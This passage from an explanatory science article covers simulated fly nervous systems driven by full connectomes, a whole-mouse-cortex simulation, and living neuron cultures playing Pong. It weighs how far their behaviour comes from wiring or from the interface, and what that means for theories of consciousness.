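Two newer maps cover the nerve cord as well as the brain. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* presents the map of a female fly, and Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, announced the map of a male, the largest brain map to date. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, simulated both networks in virtual bodies. The female network has 155,858 neurons and 41.8 million synapses, and the male network has 166,700 and 124 million. In the basic tests, a fixed rule converted spikes from the simulated motor neurons into joint movements, without a trained controller.

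Some behaviour came from the wiring. Sugar on the mouthparts made both flies extend the proboscis, the feeding tube, in all five runs. When something pushed a leg joint, the leg resisted. A dark disc growing on one side of the male fly activated the neurons that trigger take-off.

Muñoz Arias scrambled the wiring to test whether it mattered. The motor neuron for feeding stopped firing when the connections went to random targets across the whole nervous system, but kept firing when each connection moved only to another neuron of the same type. So feeding depended on which types of neuron connect to which, but not on which individual neurons do.

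Neither fly could stand up, coordinate six legs or stay level in the air. Muñoz Arias had to add engineered controllers for walking and flight, which the simulated brain could steer. Sugar under the feet makes living flies feed, but it never made either simulated fly feed. The signal has to cross three or four connections to reach the feeding neuron, and it arrives far too weak if the strength of each connection depends only on its number of synapses. Muñoz Arias also had to remove one smell pathway, because otherwise an odour set off activity that never died down in about 7,900 of the female's neurons. The model comes with a numbered list of about 150 assumptions.

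### Once round the loop

The resisting leg shows how a virtual world and a simulated nervous system affect each other without a trained controller between them. For example, the program might bend a joint of the male fly's leg for a fifth of a second.

1. The push changes the angle of the joint. Every millisecond, the program reads the angle and how fast it is changing.
2. The program converts these readings into firing rates for the sensory neurons that monitor that joint in a living fly, up to 200 spikes a second, and generates random spikes at those rates.
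3. Each spike reaches the next neurons 1.8 milliseconds later. There it changes a quantity g by 0.18 millivolts per synapse, upwards if the connection excites and downwards if it inhibits. Every tenth of a millisecond, the program updates the voltage v of each neuron according to

   20 dv/dt = −52 − v + g,

   where t is in milliseconds and g fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. A neuron that reaches −45 millivolts fires and returns to −52.
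4. The motor neurons that straighten the leg fire faster, by about 7.5 spikes a second in tests with the motors switched off. Each spike raises the activation a of a simulated muscle by 0.4(1 − a), and the activation fades within a few hundredths of a second. The more activation there is, the harder the muscle turns the joint.
5. A physics program works out how the leg moves under the push and the muscle together. The joint bends less than it would have done, so the next reading in step 1 is different.

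The equation in step 3 implies that a single connection rarely has much effect. After a single burst of input, v rises by at most 0.157 times the initial jump in g. For a resting neuron to fire, v must rise by 7 millivolts, so g has to jump by about 44, which takes simultaneous spikes through nearly 250 excitatory synapses.

Late in the push, the joint moved 73 per cent as far as it did with the motors off. However, the reflex depended on guesses about the senses. Muñoz Arias guessed a maximum rate of 200 spikes a second, and no reflex appeared when the maximum was 100. The reflex depended much less on the muscles. In the male fly, it still appeared with all 20 alternatives that Muñoz Arias tried, including a simulated electric motor.

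The leg affects the simulated neurons only through the spikes in step 2, so a metal leg that sent the same readings would produce the same states in them.

### A mouse cortex without a mouse

Researchers have simulated far more of a mammal's brain, but without giving it anything to do. In November 2025, a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo reported a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It was one of the largest simulations yet of a mammalian cortex with detailed neurons. Each neuron has many interacting compartments, whereas a neuron in Shiu's model is a single point. Nobody has mapped every synapse in a mouse, so the team assembled the cortex from databases of cell types and of connections between regions.

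The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity in a model of the mouse cortex. That is too slow to control a robot mouse in a real room, though a virtual room could be slowed down to match. The model's makers can compare its patterns of activity with recordings from living mice, but they cannot compare behaviour, because the model has no body or surroundings. It also does not learn, and it lacks the chemical signals that shift a brain between states such as sleep and waking.

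### Neurons playing Pong

In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues at the company Cortical Labs described DishBrain, a system that connects living neurons to a virtual world, in the journal *Neuron*. They grew about 800,000 neurons, taken from mouse embryos or derived from human stem cells, on a chip covered in electrodes and connected the chip to a version of the arcade game *Pong*. The electrodes stimulated the culture with electrical pulses. The position of the stimulated electrode encoded the ball's height, and the pulse rate encoded its distance from the paddle. Activity in other parts of the culture moved the paddle up or down.

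The researchers had no obvious way to reward a dish of cells, so they relied on Friston's free energy principle, which suggests that neurons will change their activity to make their input more predictable. The culture received a short, regular burst of pulses when the paddle hit the ball and four seconds of random stimulation when the paddle missed.

Rallies became longer within about five minutes of play. Cultures that got no feedback about hits and misses did not improve, and neither did a chip without cells, so the game and the electronics alone do not explain the improvement. The cultures still played poorly, and most rallies were very short, but the experiment is good evidence that living neurons can adapt to a virtual world when their activity has consequences there. The game had to run in real time because the cells were alive.

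The paper's title said that the neurons "exhibit sentience". Kagan's team defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes". In 2023 thirty neuroscientists, with Fuat Balci as first author, objected in the same journal to the claims of intelligence and sentience. Kagan and colleagues defended their definition in a reply, and later called for researchers to agree on a shared vocabulary. Their definition does not mention experience, and a thermostat that learned a household's habits would arguably satisfy it. Most people who read that neurons are sentient will think the neurons feel something, which the experiment did not test.

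Cortical Labs has since begun selling a similar system, the CL1. In 2026 an independent developer, Sean Cole, used one to connect about 200,000 human neurons to *Doom*. As with the flies, it takes careful controls to work out how much of the skill comes from the neurons and how much from the software that translates between them and the game.

### What behaviour can show

One of Muñoz Arias's experiments shows how easily an interface can take the credit from a brain, or give it credit it has not earned. Minnick and colleagues had reported that a simulated female fly found its way to food by smell, and that flies with shuffled wiring could not. In their system, a hand-written rule multiplied the movement of the legs on the side with more odour by

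1 − 0.8|e|v,

where e is the difference in odour between left and right. The brain supplied only v, a single number for how attractive the smell was. If v is 0, the legs move equally and the fly does not turn. If v is 1 and e is 0.5, the legs on the smellier side slow to 60 per cent and the fly turns towards the food.

Muñoz Arias rebuilt the system and counted how many of 32 food sources each fly reached, on average.

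| Nervous system | Brain supplies v | v fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Smell-learning centre damaged | 2.7 | 24.8 |

Finding food takes only the right value of v, as the last column shows, although the middle column suggests that it takes a real fly's wiring. With the rule switched off, the intact fly reached 1.9 sources, no better than a random walk.

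Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues illustrate the general point with a pocket watch in *Virtually Impossible*. A few lines of code can draw hands that turn at the right speeds, but the drawing has no spring, so it can't show what happens when someone tightens the spring or forgets to wind it. They also borrow Herbert Simon's example of an ant whose complicated path across a beach mostly reflects the shape of the sand. Lifelike behaviour may likewise depend a good deal on the virtual world.

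Better controls can show that the behaviour comes from the wiring, as they did for feeding and the leg reflex. This supports the functionalist argument's second premise, that a simulation can share a brain's causal organisation, but not its first, that whatever shares the organisation shares the experience. People with a complete spinal cord injury may pull a leg away from a pinch they cannot feel, so even a faithfully copied reflex may involve no feeling. Consciousness can also occur without behaviour, as when Scott Smith was conscious under curare but unable to move.

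Mineault writes that "virtual fly brains are not conscious". The article's reasons are that most of the demonstrations lack a full loop from sensation to movement and that a connectome leaves out much of what neurons do. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone has copied a fly, but they don't rule out experience in an imperfect copy. Scientists also disagree about whether living flies are conscious. If flies aren't, a functionalist has no reason to expect even a perfect copy to be conscious.

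Theories of consciousness disagree about what to measure instead of behaviour.

| Theory | What to find out | Simulated fly | Living neurons playing *Pong* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism, on Kanai and Ma's test | Whether disturbing it has the same effects as disturbing a conscious brain | Some circuits resemble a living fly's, but standing and walking fail | Nobody has identified a conscious brain with the same organisation |
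| Integrated information theory | How its physical parts affect one another | The parts to examine are the computer's circuits | The parts to examine include the cells |
| Seth's biological naturalism | Whether it is alive and produces its own parts | It isn't | The cells are alive, though people feed them |
| Enactive view | Whether it keeps itself going by sensing and acting | It doesn't | Playing well does not help the cells survive |

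Researchers cannot calculate Φ for anything as large as a culture of 800,000 neurons. A programmer can easily run an equivalent of the magnetic-pulse test in a simulation by disturbing any group of neurons and recording everything that follows, but the evidence that the test detects consciousness still rests on people's reports.

Theories such as Lamme's tie experience to feedback in the brain, and behaviour may not show whether that feedback is present. For vision, Muñoz Arias used a separate model of the fly's visual system, removed the inputs of the matching neurons in the connectome, and copied the model's output into them. The rest of the brain could then no longer influence those neurons. The male fly still turned with a rotating drum and responded to the looming disc, so someone watching it would not have noticed the missing feedback.

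The functionalist's measurement is the most practical for now, at least in flies. In the male fly, the sense organs that detect rotation in flight also drive the muscles that power the wings. When Muñoz Arias disabled three relay neurons on that path in the simulation, the firing rate of one group of wing motor neurons fell by 31 per cent. A biologist could silence the same three neurons in a living fly and see whether the rate falls by a similar amount. Kanai and Ma would need many such results before they could say that the simulation has the fly's organisation.
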